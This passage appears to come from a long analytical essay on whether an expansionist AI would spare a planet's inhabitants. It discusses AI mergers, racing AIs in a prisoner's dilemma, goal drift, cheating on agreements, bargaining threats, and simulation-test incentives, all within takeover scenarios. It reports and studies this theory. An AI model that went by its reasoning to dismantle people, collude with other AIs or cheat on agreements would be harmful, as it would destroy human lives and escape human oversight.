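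A single discovery could be worth that much. By Ord's figures, it would only need to make the agent's probes about one part in a million faster. But people with present-day technology seem unlikely to provide such a discovery to an agent that already has a copy of everything they know. Option value also declines over time, because the more the agent learns, the less likely anything on the planet is to surprise it. The argument may therefore only postpone the decision.

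The agent does have one good reason to postpone dismantling people: it can check their uploads only while they are alive, by running each upload beside the living person and seeing whether the two behave alike.

Chakrabarti's letter adds that destroying the biosphere and later restoring it might take more resources than keeping it. That depends mainly on how much keeping it would delay the visitor. A visitor that can start work on another planet might spare this one without slowing down, and would then give up little besides the planet's rock. Rebuilding oceans, forests and people from records would need just as much rock and a lot of extra work.

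The comparison reverses for an AI in a hurry on its home planet. A year's delay would lose it about 3 galaxies, while destroying the biosphere and devoting a whole star system to restoring it a million years later would lose it one star. So the restoration argument works best for agents that would lose little by sparing the planet anyway.

### Smart's transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart values other minds for having developed independently. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposed that sufficiently advanced civilizations move into ever smaller and denser computers instead of spreading through space. They end up in something like a black hole, where he thinks they can merge with others that have done the same. Each would bring "locally unique, finite and incomplete" knowledge to compare with the rest, he writes in *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021). A young civilization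 that received messages or probes from an older one would become more like the older one and have less to add. He therefore suggests that advanced civilizations may have an ethical rule against contact.

This would be a better reason to spare the planet than any in Chakrabarti's letter, because a scan made today would record an unfinished civilization. It would also be a reason to leave people free, since interfering would spoil what the agent was waiting for.

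However, the agent at the star has already chosen to expand. Smart regards civilizations that resist transcension as developmental failures and expects them to be very rare, but one might be enough, because a rule against contact doesn't stop a civilization that ignores it. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts how Tipler, building on an argument by Hart, asked what would happen if a single civilization sent out self-copying probes.

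Smart expects failures to be rare because he compares the universe to an organism, whose development reliably ends in the same form. Organisms develop reliably because selection removed those that didn't. For the universe to develop reliably for the same reason, universes would have to reproduce and undergo selection, which some cosmologists have proposed but nobody has observed. A reader of his 2021 essay objected that what Smart calls development is cultural, since people's beliefs and behavior depend on the culture they grow up in. Smart replied that adults everywhere are more predictable than the young, but he conceded that little science today could prove or disprove his belief that advanced minds become more ethical.

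Smart's hypothesis also requires civilizations to converge yet remain different. If they all end up in the same place, they may also arrive at much the same science and so have less to teach each other. Smart expects them to go through similar broad stages but differ in the details, so a young civilization's worth to an advanced one depends on how much the advanced one cares about those details.

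He does propose tests. If the hypothesis is right, radio leakage from other civilizations should stop, without exception, as they develop machine intelligence. Planets with signs of life should also be scarcer in the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where the older civilizations would be. The lack of detected signals is much weaker evidence, because we would also detect none if there were no other civilizations. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* explains that the hypothesis assumes life has arisen at a consistent average rate.

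### Making use of what it absorbs

An agent that wants more than an archive has to make sense of what it has stored. A brain holds its knowledge in connections that differ from person to person, so the agent can't copy a skill out of one mind as it would copy a file. It can run the upload and ask it questions, but then it must provide a body and surroundings that keep the person sane, and translate everything that passes between them. Moravec's uploads used their own resources for this translation, but at the star the agent would have to supply them.

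Much of what it translated would be repetition. Nearly everyone knows how to recognize a face and open a door, and millions of people have learned the same chemistry. The duplicates would hardly matter for storage, since storage for everyone would weigh 37 kilograms, but the agent would have to read a lot to find what only one person knows.

An AI that humans built would understand them more easily than an alien agent would, but it would learn less from them. Chakrabarti tells the AI that its data, and perhaps its way of thinking, may have a lot in common with humanity's, because it learned from human writing. He offers this as a sign of kinship, but it also means that the AI already has much of what it could get by absorbing people.

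Uploads also have goals. If the agent runs them on computers it depends on, those computers will contain minds that can plan and may hate it for what it did to their planet. Suppose running them is worth a billionth of the agent's resources, and a successful revolt would make it lose everything. Running them is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a revolt is below one in a billion. The agent could lower that chance by running them on isolated machines and checking their output, but using them would then take more resources.

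An agent could also take on foreign goals gradually. Moravec's humans stopped being human by buying one program after another from the AIs, and an agent that built parts of human minds into its own thinking could change its goals in the same way. It might want a person's judgment about strategy and find that the judgment depends on what the person cares about. The agent has reason to avoid this, because if its goals change, it will probably do less for the goals it has now.

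The agent could edit out a mind's foreign goals before using it. But people's ideas depend partly on what they want, so the edit would remove some of the independent thinking the agent wanted. If the agent mainly wants facts, it is safer to copy those out and delete the person. The person would then not survive under any of the theories of identity.

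## Mergers between agents of similar power

Unlike the inhabitants of the planet, an equal can refuse absorption. Suppose two expansionist agents of equal strength reach the same uninhabited region, and each wants all of it. Each would win a war half the time, but the war would destroy a fifth of the region's resources, so each expects to get

½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4

of the region by fighting. If they share it peacefully, each gets 0.5. Every split that gives both of them more than 0.4 falls within Fearon's bargaining range. But if one agent later grows faster than the other, it may have no reason to keep to the treaty.

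They could avoid this problem by becoming one agent. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies. If the companies trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts and miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of this, but the merged company has to keep making sure that its managers and staff serve its interests rather than their own. Two AIs could build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities, then give it all their property and information. They would only have to check its goals once, while building it. Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent for this reason.

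### The weighted sum

If the original agents have utilities U₁ and U₂, their successor maximizes the expected value of

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are zero or more and add up to 1.

The argument for this formula comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a group and each of its members maximize expected utility, and the group considers one option at least as good as another whenever every member does. Then, as the pseudonymous writer Diffractor explains in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect any decision.

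Giving each builder a fixed weight prevents a successor from making trades that together leave both builders worse off. If the weights changed between decisions, the successor could take 2 units from the first builder to give 1 to the second, then take 2 from the second to give 1 to the first. Each builder would end up 1 unit worse off than if the successor had done neither.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. That objection doesn't affect the merger, because the two agents only want to avoid a plan when another would be better for both of them, and aren't trying to find out what is morally right.

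### How bargaining sets the weights

The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. A successor that gives one builder a weight of 1 and the other 0 satisfies it perfectly well, but the other builder would rather fight. The weights therefore depend on what each side could get without a deal. If the first agent would win a war with probability p, the war would destroy a share c of the region, and the two agents split the savings from peace equally, the first agent gets

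p(1 − c) + c/2.

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, each agent gets 0.5. With p = 0.7 and the same c, the first agent gets 0.66 and the second gets 0.34.

The agents then have to find weights that produce those shares, which may be impossible if both have linear utility and want the same resources. If the first agent's goals have a weight of 0.51, the successor devotes the entire region to them, and if the weight is exactly 0.5, it is indifferent to how the region is divided.

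A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay about combining people's preferences in one AI, gave a similar example. One agent cares only about turning 90% of the universe into paperclips, and the other only about turning 90% of it into staples. Each has a 30% chance of succeeding if they fight, so both would rather toss a fair coin for the universe. No expected-utility maximizer prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, but the agents can toss the coin themselves and build a successor that serves the winner. The loser would want to back out, so both must hand over their resources before the coin lands.

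Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, found that two well-known rules for dividing gains, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, cannot represent the preferences of an expected-utility maximizer. The merging agents could use either rule to reach their agreement, but their successor couldn't adopt it as its own goal.

Diminishing returns make a merger easier. Suppose each agent's utility is the square root of its share of the region. Equal weights now give each agent half, and a weight of 2/3 gives the first agent 80%. War is also less attractive, because it is a gamble. Each agent would accept a guaranteed 20% of the region rather than an even chance of winning what the war left.

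They gain even more if they want different things. Suppose utility is linear again, and the first agent gets 0.8 of the region's value from its starlight and 0.2 from its rock, while the second agent's shares are the reverse.

| Outcome | First agent expects | Second agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Each takes half of everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Merger with equal weights | 0.8 | 0.8 |

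The successor uses all the starlight for the first agent's goals and all the rock for the second's. It does the same for any weights between 0.2 and 0.8, so the agents don't have to agree on exact weights. They could get the same division by treaty, but a merger would leave neither of them as a separate agent that could later break the deal.

### Economies of scale

A shared goal could also make the combined agent more efficient. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, observes that large companies can spread fixed costs over more output, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies eventually stop growing. Dai argues that a company staffed by AIs that all want the same thing would avoid most of this cost, because much of it comes from employees having different aims. The AIs don't need explicit utility functions. They could be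 copies of one AI, or different AIs loyal to one person.

Agents that merge could avoid losses caused by hiding information from each other. For example, a supplier can make a machine for $2. One customer would pay up to $10 for it and another up to $4, but the supplier doesn't know which is which, and both have reason to understate its value to them. The supplier makes a profit of $8 if it sells one machine at $10, but only $4 if it sells two at $4. It therefore charges $10, and the second customer goes without a machine worth $2 more to them than it costs to make. If all three had the same goal, the customers would report the machine's value truthfully, and both would get one.

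Dai concludes that, if only output matters, it might be best for copies of one AI to control the whole economy. He expects some countries to realize this and put all their industry under a single AI, which would let them outcompete countries that refused.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that agents with the same goal still have to communicate. In his experience of large companies, the problem was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand easily, rather than any disagreement with its aims. Dai answered that a company could run its divisions almost as separate businesses and coordinate them only where this clearly helped. Shah became more convinced that conflicting interests were the bigger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had told him that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Dai also recalled that many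 Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

Dai's argument gives agents a convincing reason to combine when they can, but it doesn't show that one agent will end up running everything. Shah pointed out that a less efficient country doesn't vanish. Dai answered that it falls behind and ends up with little say over the universe, which seems right if the competition is for unclaimed territory.

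### When the builders disagree about the facts

Fixed weights work only if the builders have the same beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 units of utility from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance it will look green, while Bob thinks the reverse. They know they disagree, and neither changes their mind.

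With equal fixed weights, the robot cuts the cake in half and each of them gets 20. But they could tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each of them then expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Both prefer this plan, which is effectively a bet. Critch proves that no fixed weights can produce it, and that every robot with fixed weights is worse for at least one of the two.

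He also proves what an efficient robot has to do in general. It judges each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, and after each observation o it adjusts the weights by how likely each party thought that observation was:

new w₁ / new w₂ = (w₁ / w₂) × (P₁(o) / P₂(o)).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, so she gets the whole cake. If the parties have the same beliefs, the ratio P₁(o) / P₂(o) is always 1 and the weights never change, as in Harsanyi's case.

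Dai had suggested in 2008 that the successor should average its builders' beliefs as well as their utilities. In the cake example, that robot would see the color, find that an equal split still gave the highest total utility, and cut the cake in half. Alice and Bob would each forgo the 7 units they expected to gain from betting.

Over time, these bets could turn a merger of equals into a takeover. If every observation is 20% more likely on one agent's beliefs than on the other's, the better predictor's weight grows about 9,100-fold relative to the other's after 50 observations. Both agents accept this at the start because each expects to be the better predictor. Two superintelligences might have little to bet on because they agree about most facts, but they would still have to be careful about the rest. Critch warns that his rule suits parties who already know each other's evidence. If only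 one side has seen some piece of evidence, the other side may do better to offer it some weight in exchange for the information.

### Trusting the deal

To agree on a merger, each agent has to know that the successor will serve the agreed goal. Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI during its construction than to prove what program an existing one was running. The agents can also design the successor to serve only one agent's goals if the other doesn't transfer its resources, so that neither loses by transferring first.

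This assumes they can tell what goals a finished program has. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs may not have explicit utility functions, and that reading each other's source code might be like humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. This is a strong objection for AIs whose goals are stored somewhere in a huge neural network. They might still design a successor together and test how it behaves, but a test can't cover every situation the successor will face over billions of years. Agents with readable goals could merge more easily, which might tempt others to simplify their own goals before merging, perhaps before they understand what they would give up.

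Some agents have goals that no single utility function can describe, because they can't rank every pair of outcomes. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) extend Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to such cases in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, using a set of utility functions for each member and a set of ways to combine them. Agents like this could merge, but their successor might also be unable to choose between some options.

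Each agent also has reason to exaggerate its strength before the deal. If the first agent convinces the second that it would win 70% of the time instead of 50%, its share rises from 0.5 to 0.66. But as with Fearon's states, exaggerating strength can lead to war. Claiming to want something ten times as much shouldn't help, because the other agent can divide the weight by ten.

An agent can gain from making a threat even when it isn't bluffing. Diffractor explains in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the strategies the two sides would follow without a deal determine the point from which they bargain. Suppose the first agent commits to a more destructive war, which would leave it with an expected payoff of 0.35 and the second agent with 0.15. If they split the savings from peace equally, the first agent gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, even though the war it threatens would be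 worse for both. The second agent has the same reason to make threats.

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AIs able to make binding commitments might lock in incompatible demands. It proposes looking for changes to bargaining strategies that make every party better off, whatever its original strategy. For example, two agents that can't agree on a split might still agree to simulate their war and accept the result, which would save the fifth of the region that a real war would destroy. They wouldn't need to agree on what was fair, but they would need to trust the simulation and each other's promise to accept its result.

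### Why this doesn't help the planet

Giving the people's preferences a weight of two billionths in a merged utility function would be enough to save their planet, just as it was when the agent itself cared about them. So why wouldn't the agent offer them a merger?

An indifferent agent would grant that weight only if it would lose at least as much by taking the planet. In the decision rule, C would have to be at least as large as V, so the agent would have no reason to take the planet even without a merger. A merger therefore can't get the inhabitants more than their power to resist already gives them. An equal gets half the region because it could destroy or win a large part of it.

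The planet also adds almost nothing to the agent's scale, and its inhabitants probably couldn't check a successor designed by a far more capable agent. They might offer information in exchange for weight in the successor's goals, but the agent could scan their brains instead.

Mergers between stronger agents could leave weaker ones, such as people, worse off. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs able to merge their goals won't need laws to keep peace among themselves. If he is right, the rule-of-law argument for sparing people holds only while AIs find it hard to merge.

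Weaker parties may do better if they agree to merge early. *Coalitional agency* suggests that the less intelligent parts of an agent might keep significant influence as other parts become much smarter, by locking it in beforehand. Humans might similarly secure a permanent weight in a joint successor while an AI still needed their cooperation. The successor would have no reason to reduce that weight later, since doing so would work against its own goal. But under Critch's rule, the humans would lose nearly all of that weight if they kept betting on their own beliefs against the AI's more accurate ones. They could prevent this by adopting the AI's beliefs before the merger, if they could be sure it was reporting them honestly.

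## Distance, rivalry and the pressure to use everything

Distance can split one agent into many. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so sending a message across it and getting a reply takes about 200,000 years. A branch of the agent that finds an inhabited planet on the far side can't usefully ask home what to do, so it has to follow the instructions it left with or decide for itself.

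### Goal drift

Over such times, the branches may come to want different things. Copying errors are one possible cause, but an agent can make them extremely rare by storing several copies of its goals and correcting each bit by majority vote. Suppose the goals take up 10¹⁵ bits, Moravec's figure for a brain, and each stored bit has a one in a billion chance of flipping in a year. With nine copies, the vote on a bit goes wrong only if at least five of its copies flip in the same year. The chance of that is about 10⁻⁴³ a year per bit, or 10⁻²⁸ a year for all the goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

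This works best if the agent keeps its goals in a file that it never rewrites as it thinks. If its goals are spread through everything it has learned, branches that learn different things could come to want different things even if every copy was exact. Two perfect copies will also compete for the matter between them if each wants as much computing as possible at its own star.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the center can punish breakaway branches only early on, while the home economy is growing and innovating quickly and can send richer and more advanced forces after them. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, a branch moving outward at full speed is practically out of reach. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* adds that a single lasting failure of control could undo all the successes, and suggests that a civilization that values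 central control may be tempted to ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limit.

### The case for staying small

A civilization might also stay small because it has no use for more territory. Ćirković's *Against the Empire* (2008) contrasts two deliberately extreme models. The "Empire-State" spreads from star to star, adding resources and minds almost without limit. The "City-State" stays in its home system, perhaps brings in material from nearby stars, and concentrates on using its resources more efficiently. Past a certain size, signal delays, limited bandwidth and noise would make the City-State less efficient.

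Ćirković thinks advanced civilizations will mostly resemble the City-State. His main reason is that the urge to fill every niche and leave many descendants comes from natural selection, and a society of uploads or machines has no genes to pass on. A civilization that stays home also needn't run short of energy. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of the dead star holds at least ten times as much. Conquest is expensive, and he thinks it cost Spain and Portugal more than it brought in. A fleet built for conquest can also help a tyrant at home, and colonists would destroy the biospheres of the worlds they settled. Astronomers have also found no galaxy-spanning civilization, here or in neighboring galaxies.

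The planet in our case would be safe from a City-State, which would send at most a few tiny probes to watch it. But these arguments don't show that an agent with an open-ended goal would stay home. Without the biological motive for expansion, it would still have Bostrom's instrumental one. Efficiency wouldn't remove the reason to expand either. Converting its star's entire mass into energy would yield at most a few hundred times as much as fusion, but at least 10²¹ other stars are within reach, so an agent that always wants more would convert its own star and expand to others. The argument about signal delays is stronger, since a mind can't think quickly if its parts are light-years apart. But it applies less to goals an agent can pursue separately at each star, such as running large numbers of happy minds.

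*Fermi's Paradox* (2009) describes a related proposal by Haqq-Misra and Baum, in which rapid expansion is unsustainable and civilizations spread very slowly, if at all. Slow expansion would delay the agent's arrival, perhaps for a very long time, but wouldn't affect what it did when it got there.

The main objection, which Smart's hypothesis also faced, is that one exception is enough. Forgan (2019) writes in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* that self-copying probes from a single civilization could explore every star in the Milky Way in about ten million years, perhaps sooner. He doubts that a galaxy-wide ban would hold, because a few individuals in one civilization could eventually build such probes illegally. If there are 1,000 civilizations and each has a 99.9% chance of staying home, the chance that all of them do is 37%.

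In *If loud aliens explain human earliness, quiet aliens are also rare*, Hanson and colleagues (2021) distinguish "loud" civilizations, which expand visibly, from quiet ones. They estimate that if loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever been active in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations turn loud. The estimate rests on their theory that loud aliens explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history.

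Ćirković mentions that efficient City-States could contain any neighbor that tries to build an empire. To do this, they would have to watch the space around them and be able to fight there, so they would need to control much more territory than they lived in.

### Burning the commons

When many colonists expand at once, competition can determine how they behave. *The Great Filter* makes the evolutionary argument that those who travel too slowly, linger too long or don't reproduce become outnumbered. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models the outcome mathematically. In the model, colonists send seeds to "oases" such as stars, where each surviving seed grows into a colony and launches more. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first keeps it. Colonists differ in what they value, and their descendants inherit those values.

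On average, one colony plants

G = R / (C × A)

new colonies at the front, where R is the resources it has when it launches, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. If G were greater than 1, some colonies could launch earlier or aim farther, pull ahead of the others and still replace themselves. Their descendants would then be the front. This continues until G falls to 1, so each colony spends everything it has on speed and, on average, only one of its seeds survives.

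Small differences in speed add up. Suppose two kinds of colonist travel at half the speed of light in hops of 10 light-years, so each hop takes 20 years. The first kind strips whatever it can use and launches again after another 20 years. The second spares inhabited planets and launches again after 22. After 100,000 years, the first has advanced 25,000 light-years and the second about 23,800, and the first has claimed every star between the two frontiers. It can gain this lead without being hostile or starting out more common.

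Hanson's model has no native inhabitants, but it implies that the front would use up a planet whose resources allow rapid growth. He compares the front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists would abandon projects that take too long to yield returns, and they would miss a few oases. Hanson suggests that a front may have passed Earth long ago and left it untouched.

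It would be risky to rely on that. Hanson suggests that so much starlight goes unused because collecting most of a star's light may take too long. But in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to build solar collectors from Mercury, the collector area doubles about every seven months. If that's right, a Dyson swarm could be built quickly, which would undercut Hanson's explanation.

A planet that the front missed would later have to deal with whoever stayed behind. In his 2008 essay, Hanson argues that even a few such colonists could fill the region in time, and that competition would hardly have shaped their goals, so they might be kind or indifferent. He also thinks a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, although long-range weapons might still destroy it. That would help inhabitants who had industrialized their own system before anybody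 arrived, but the planet in our case can't resist.

Hanson gives his 2008 assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. One assumption is that colonists travel in many short hops, so selection acts over thousands of generations. Sandberg points out that long-range colonization involves few generations. If an agent launches probes at distant galaxies directly from home, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, faster variants have hardly any chance to take over.

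Agents that care about something besides speed can also imitate the fastest colonists, then pursue their other goals once the front has moved on. Instructions to do this add almost no mass to a probe. If the added mass slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. This strategy could preserve the agents' values through the race, but it doesn't help anyone living along the route, because sparing them takes time that a competitive colonist doesn't have.

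### Probes that eat probes

Colonists could also consume each other. Forgan modeled this with self-copying probes, some of which mutate into predators that take other probes apart for material. He thinks preying on other probes is probably the most energy-efficient way for a probe to copy itself.

His model has 500 stars in the part of the galaxy most suitable for life, with probes travelling between neighboring stars. Leaving out the travel, the number of prey R and predators P at each star changes as follows:

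dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = eRP − mP

The prey copy themselves at rate b, up to a local limit K. Predators destroy them at rate a, turn them into new predators at rate e, and break down at rate m. In the basic run, b = 0.6, K = 20, a = 1.33, and e and m are both 1, with populations in thousands and time in millions of years. The two populations rise and fall, with about nine million years between peaks, and then settle. Setting both populations' rates of change to zero gives about 1,000 prey and 430 predators at a star that could support 20,000 prey. Forgan also varied the growth rates, the local limits and the flow of probes between stars. Some populations never settled, but large numbers of prey persisted throughout.

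Forgan concluded that predators can't explain why we see no alien probes. But by the equations above, they remove 95% of the prey, and the rest survive only because these predators can't eat anything else and die off when prey become scarce.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think predators could also use asteroids and other raw material, as the original probes do. In their model, the predators keep multiplying when prey run short, and the prey go extinct. This fits an expansionist agent better, because it can live on rock and starlight and won't starve if it uses up everyone else. But once the prey are gone, the predators multiply about as fast as ordinary probes would have. Eating other probes only speeds up their growth temporarily and leaves them with fewer competitors.

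*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that predator probes can never wipe out probes spreading in every direction at top speed, because the predators also have to stop to copy themselves. A civilization that launched its own probes early enough could therefore survive a predatory agent somewhere, though not on its home planet. All of these models use invented rates, and none lets an agent choose whether to prey on others. They show what happens if some probes are predators, but not whether a rational agent would want to be one.

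### What a race does to the price

A month's delay costs a patient agent without rivals about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe. It can cost a competitor far more. Suppose two AIs on the same planet start with equal industries and will divide everything beyond it in proportion to the industry each has at launch. If one of them falls behind by a time t, and industry doubles every D, its share is

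1 / (1 + 2^(t/D)).

Hanson speculates that a future economy might double every two weeks. At that pace, an AI that spends four weeks protecting people's habitat ends up with industry a quarter the size of its rival's.

| Time for industry to double | Share after a four-week delay |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 47.7% |
| 4 weeks | 33.3% |
| 2 weeks | 20% |

In the last row, the AI would lose about 0.05% of everything from even an hour's delay, which is half a million times Greenblatt's upper estimate of what it would lose by preserving the Earth.

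Now suppose that each AI values the people's survival at 1% of everything, ten million times the weight that was enough for the linear agent on its own. The people survive only if both AIs spare them. With two-week doubling, the payoffs are as follows, listing the first AI's first.

| | Second AI spares | Second AI takes |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI spares** | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.20, 0.80 |
| **First AI takes** | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50 |

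This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's. Both AIs take the planet and get 0.50, although each would get 0.51 if both spared it. Even an AI that was sure its rival would spare the people would have to value their survival at 30% of everything to spare them itself.

Christiano thinks this sort of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He points out that going a couple of days faster hardly increases the total that AIs can get, but it can give one of them a much larger share. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he's right, people might live through the race, and the winner could then spare them by giving up only what an AI without rivals would have to.

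In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says such a race would override a small motive to keep people alive only if the AIs couldn't coordinate and sparing people would use up a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. He adds that it wouldn't help much if some AIs had no interest in rapid expansion, because the others would expand anyway unless somebody stopped them.

Rivals that start far apart lose less by waiting. Suppose two agents at a distance d from each other expand in all directions at the same speed v, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If one starts late by a time t, geometry gives the share of everything it loses as roughly

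vt / 2d,

provided that they expand much farther than d. At nearly the speed of light, a month's delay costs about 1% if the rival is 4 light-years away, 0.004% if it is 1,000 light-years away, and 0.000004% if it is a million light-years away. If the delay is longer than the rival needs to cross the distance between them, the late agent finds itself surrounded and gets almost nothing. The pressure is therefore greatest where the rivals start out together, as two AIs on the Earth would.

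### An agreement to spare inhabited regions

If both AIs had to spare the planet, they would lose the same four weeks and neither would fall behind. Each would lose only what a lone agent loses by sparing it, and would get 0.51 instead of 0.50. An agreement is possible even if only one AI cares about the people, because it could offer an indifferent rival a share of its resources to hold back. In this example, the AI that cares would gain from any deal in which it gave up less than 1% of everything, and the rival would gain from any deal that gave it more than the 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ it loses by waiting. If neither AI cares about the people, neither has a reason to agree to spare the planet.

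Each AI also has a reason to cheat on the agreement, since secretly taking the planet would get it 0.80 instead of 0.51. If a cheater that gets caught loses everything, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds 36%. Two AIs on one planet might catch cheating often enough by inspecting each other's factories. But an AI that gets far enough ahead before its rival notices may be too strong to punish, which is again a commitment problem.

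Enforcement is much harder between stars. If two agents were 1,000 light-years apart, one would learn of the other's violation 1,000 years after it happened, and any force it sent would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. Dai suggested in 1998 that the enforcers would have to be other colonists nearby. Hanson (1998), in his email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, replied that property rights could only slow the front down, so some colonists might get ahead of it, and that the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai also asked whether colonists in large regions would need to hurry only at the borders, which might leave interior planets undisturbed. In a second email that week, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched very long, but said that somebody would have to work out a model.

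One party that refuses to sign can restart the race, and so can a branch whose goals have drifted since its parent signed. The rivals could avoid both problems by merging, or by writing the agreement into the goals of every probe and inspecting each other's probes before launch. They would have to do this while they are still close together, because neither could catch a probe that had already left without the agreement in its goals.

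## Incentives from third parties: aliens, simulators and acausal trade

An agent that cares nothing for the people on the planet might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. The reward is part of G in the decision rule, and it only has to exceed what the agent gives up by sparing the planet, which is at most about a billionth of everything the agent could reach. The reward might come from an alien civilization that the agent meets later, someone running the agent in a simulation to see how it behaves, or a civilization too far away to send a message. The agent might also spare the people because powerful strangers treat agents better when those agents leave others alone.

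### Alien buyers

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares thinks an AI that kills humanity might first scan people's brains, in case it later meets aliens who would trade resources for the scans. Friendly aliens might then give the scanned people somewhere to live. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many alien civilizations, so some could care even if the average one doesn't.

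The agent might have to wait a long time for a buyer. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reasons that the nearest expansionist aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, because if they were more common, some would already have taken the Earth. Two civilizations expanding toward each other from that distance at nearly the speed of light would take 50 million years to meet. An agent that discounts the future by even one part in a million per month would place practically no value on a reward that late.

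A patient agent would still have to choose between keeping living people and keeping only records. Records take almost no resources to store, while living people need light for the whole 50 million years and may delay the agent's expansion. If the aliens would offer the same for either, the agent would dismantle the planet and trade the records. To save living people, the aliens must be willing to offer more for them, and the agent must expect this in advance. If the agent sees a 1% chance of meeting such aliens, they must offer about 2,000 galaxies more for living people than for records, which is a ten-millionth of everything the agent could reach.

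Even kind aliens might not trade with an AI to keep humans alive. Soares points out that if they want flourishing civilizations, they can create them at home with fewer resources. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research thought such a trade would require aliens to be sad about humans not existing in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. This reader gave a 5 to 10% chance that trade with aliens would make an AI care even a little about keeping people alive.

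### An agent that might be in a test

The agent may also wonder whether its world is real. Matolcsi traces the idea of using this doubt to protect people to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and gives a more detailed version. In his proposal, a civilization builds an AI that stays loyal to it, and together they come to control a large part of the universe. They use a little of their wealth to simulate societies that are about to build their first powerful AI. If the AI in a simulation takes over but leaves the people alive and free, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms the people, the simulators stop it and give it at most a computer to run on.

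An AI that takes over a real planet can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, sparing the people loses it one planet in the real world but gains it ten in a test. To pass, it must rewrite its goals so that it will never harm them, and do so before it is clever enough to see through the simulation. It can then conquer the rest of the universe. It will grow more confident that the universe is real, but by then its goals will rule out harming the people.

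Let q be the probability, in the agent's view, that it is in such a test. Let r be the reward for passing and c the cost of sparing the people, both as shares of everything the agent could otherwise reach. Sparing them pays if

qr > c.

(This is slightly too strict, because an agent in a test has no real planet to give up. The exact condition is qr > (1 − q)c.) If c is one part in a billion, the reward has to exceed these amounts:

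| Probability of being in a test | Smallest reward, as a share of everything | In galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 40 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 20,000 |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 20 million |

Ten planets would be far too little compensation, since the agent loses galaxies through delay as well as the planet itself. Matolcsi acknowledges this and offers to compensate for the delay too. He estimates that an AI would lose at most one part in 100 million from a year's delay, even if rival aliens took some of the territory. He thinks enough people care about their friends and families to compensate the AI for that loss.

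The reward for sparing people can't come from those people. Soares considers an AI that gives humans half the universe because they promise to simulate the AI later and reward it with 1% of the universe. The AI would end up with 51%, when it could have kept everything. The reward has to come from civilizations that never lost control of their AI.

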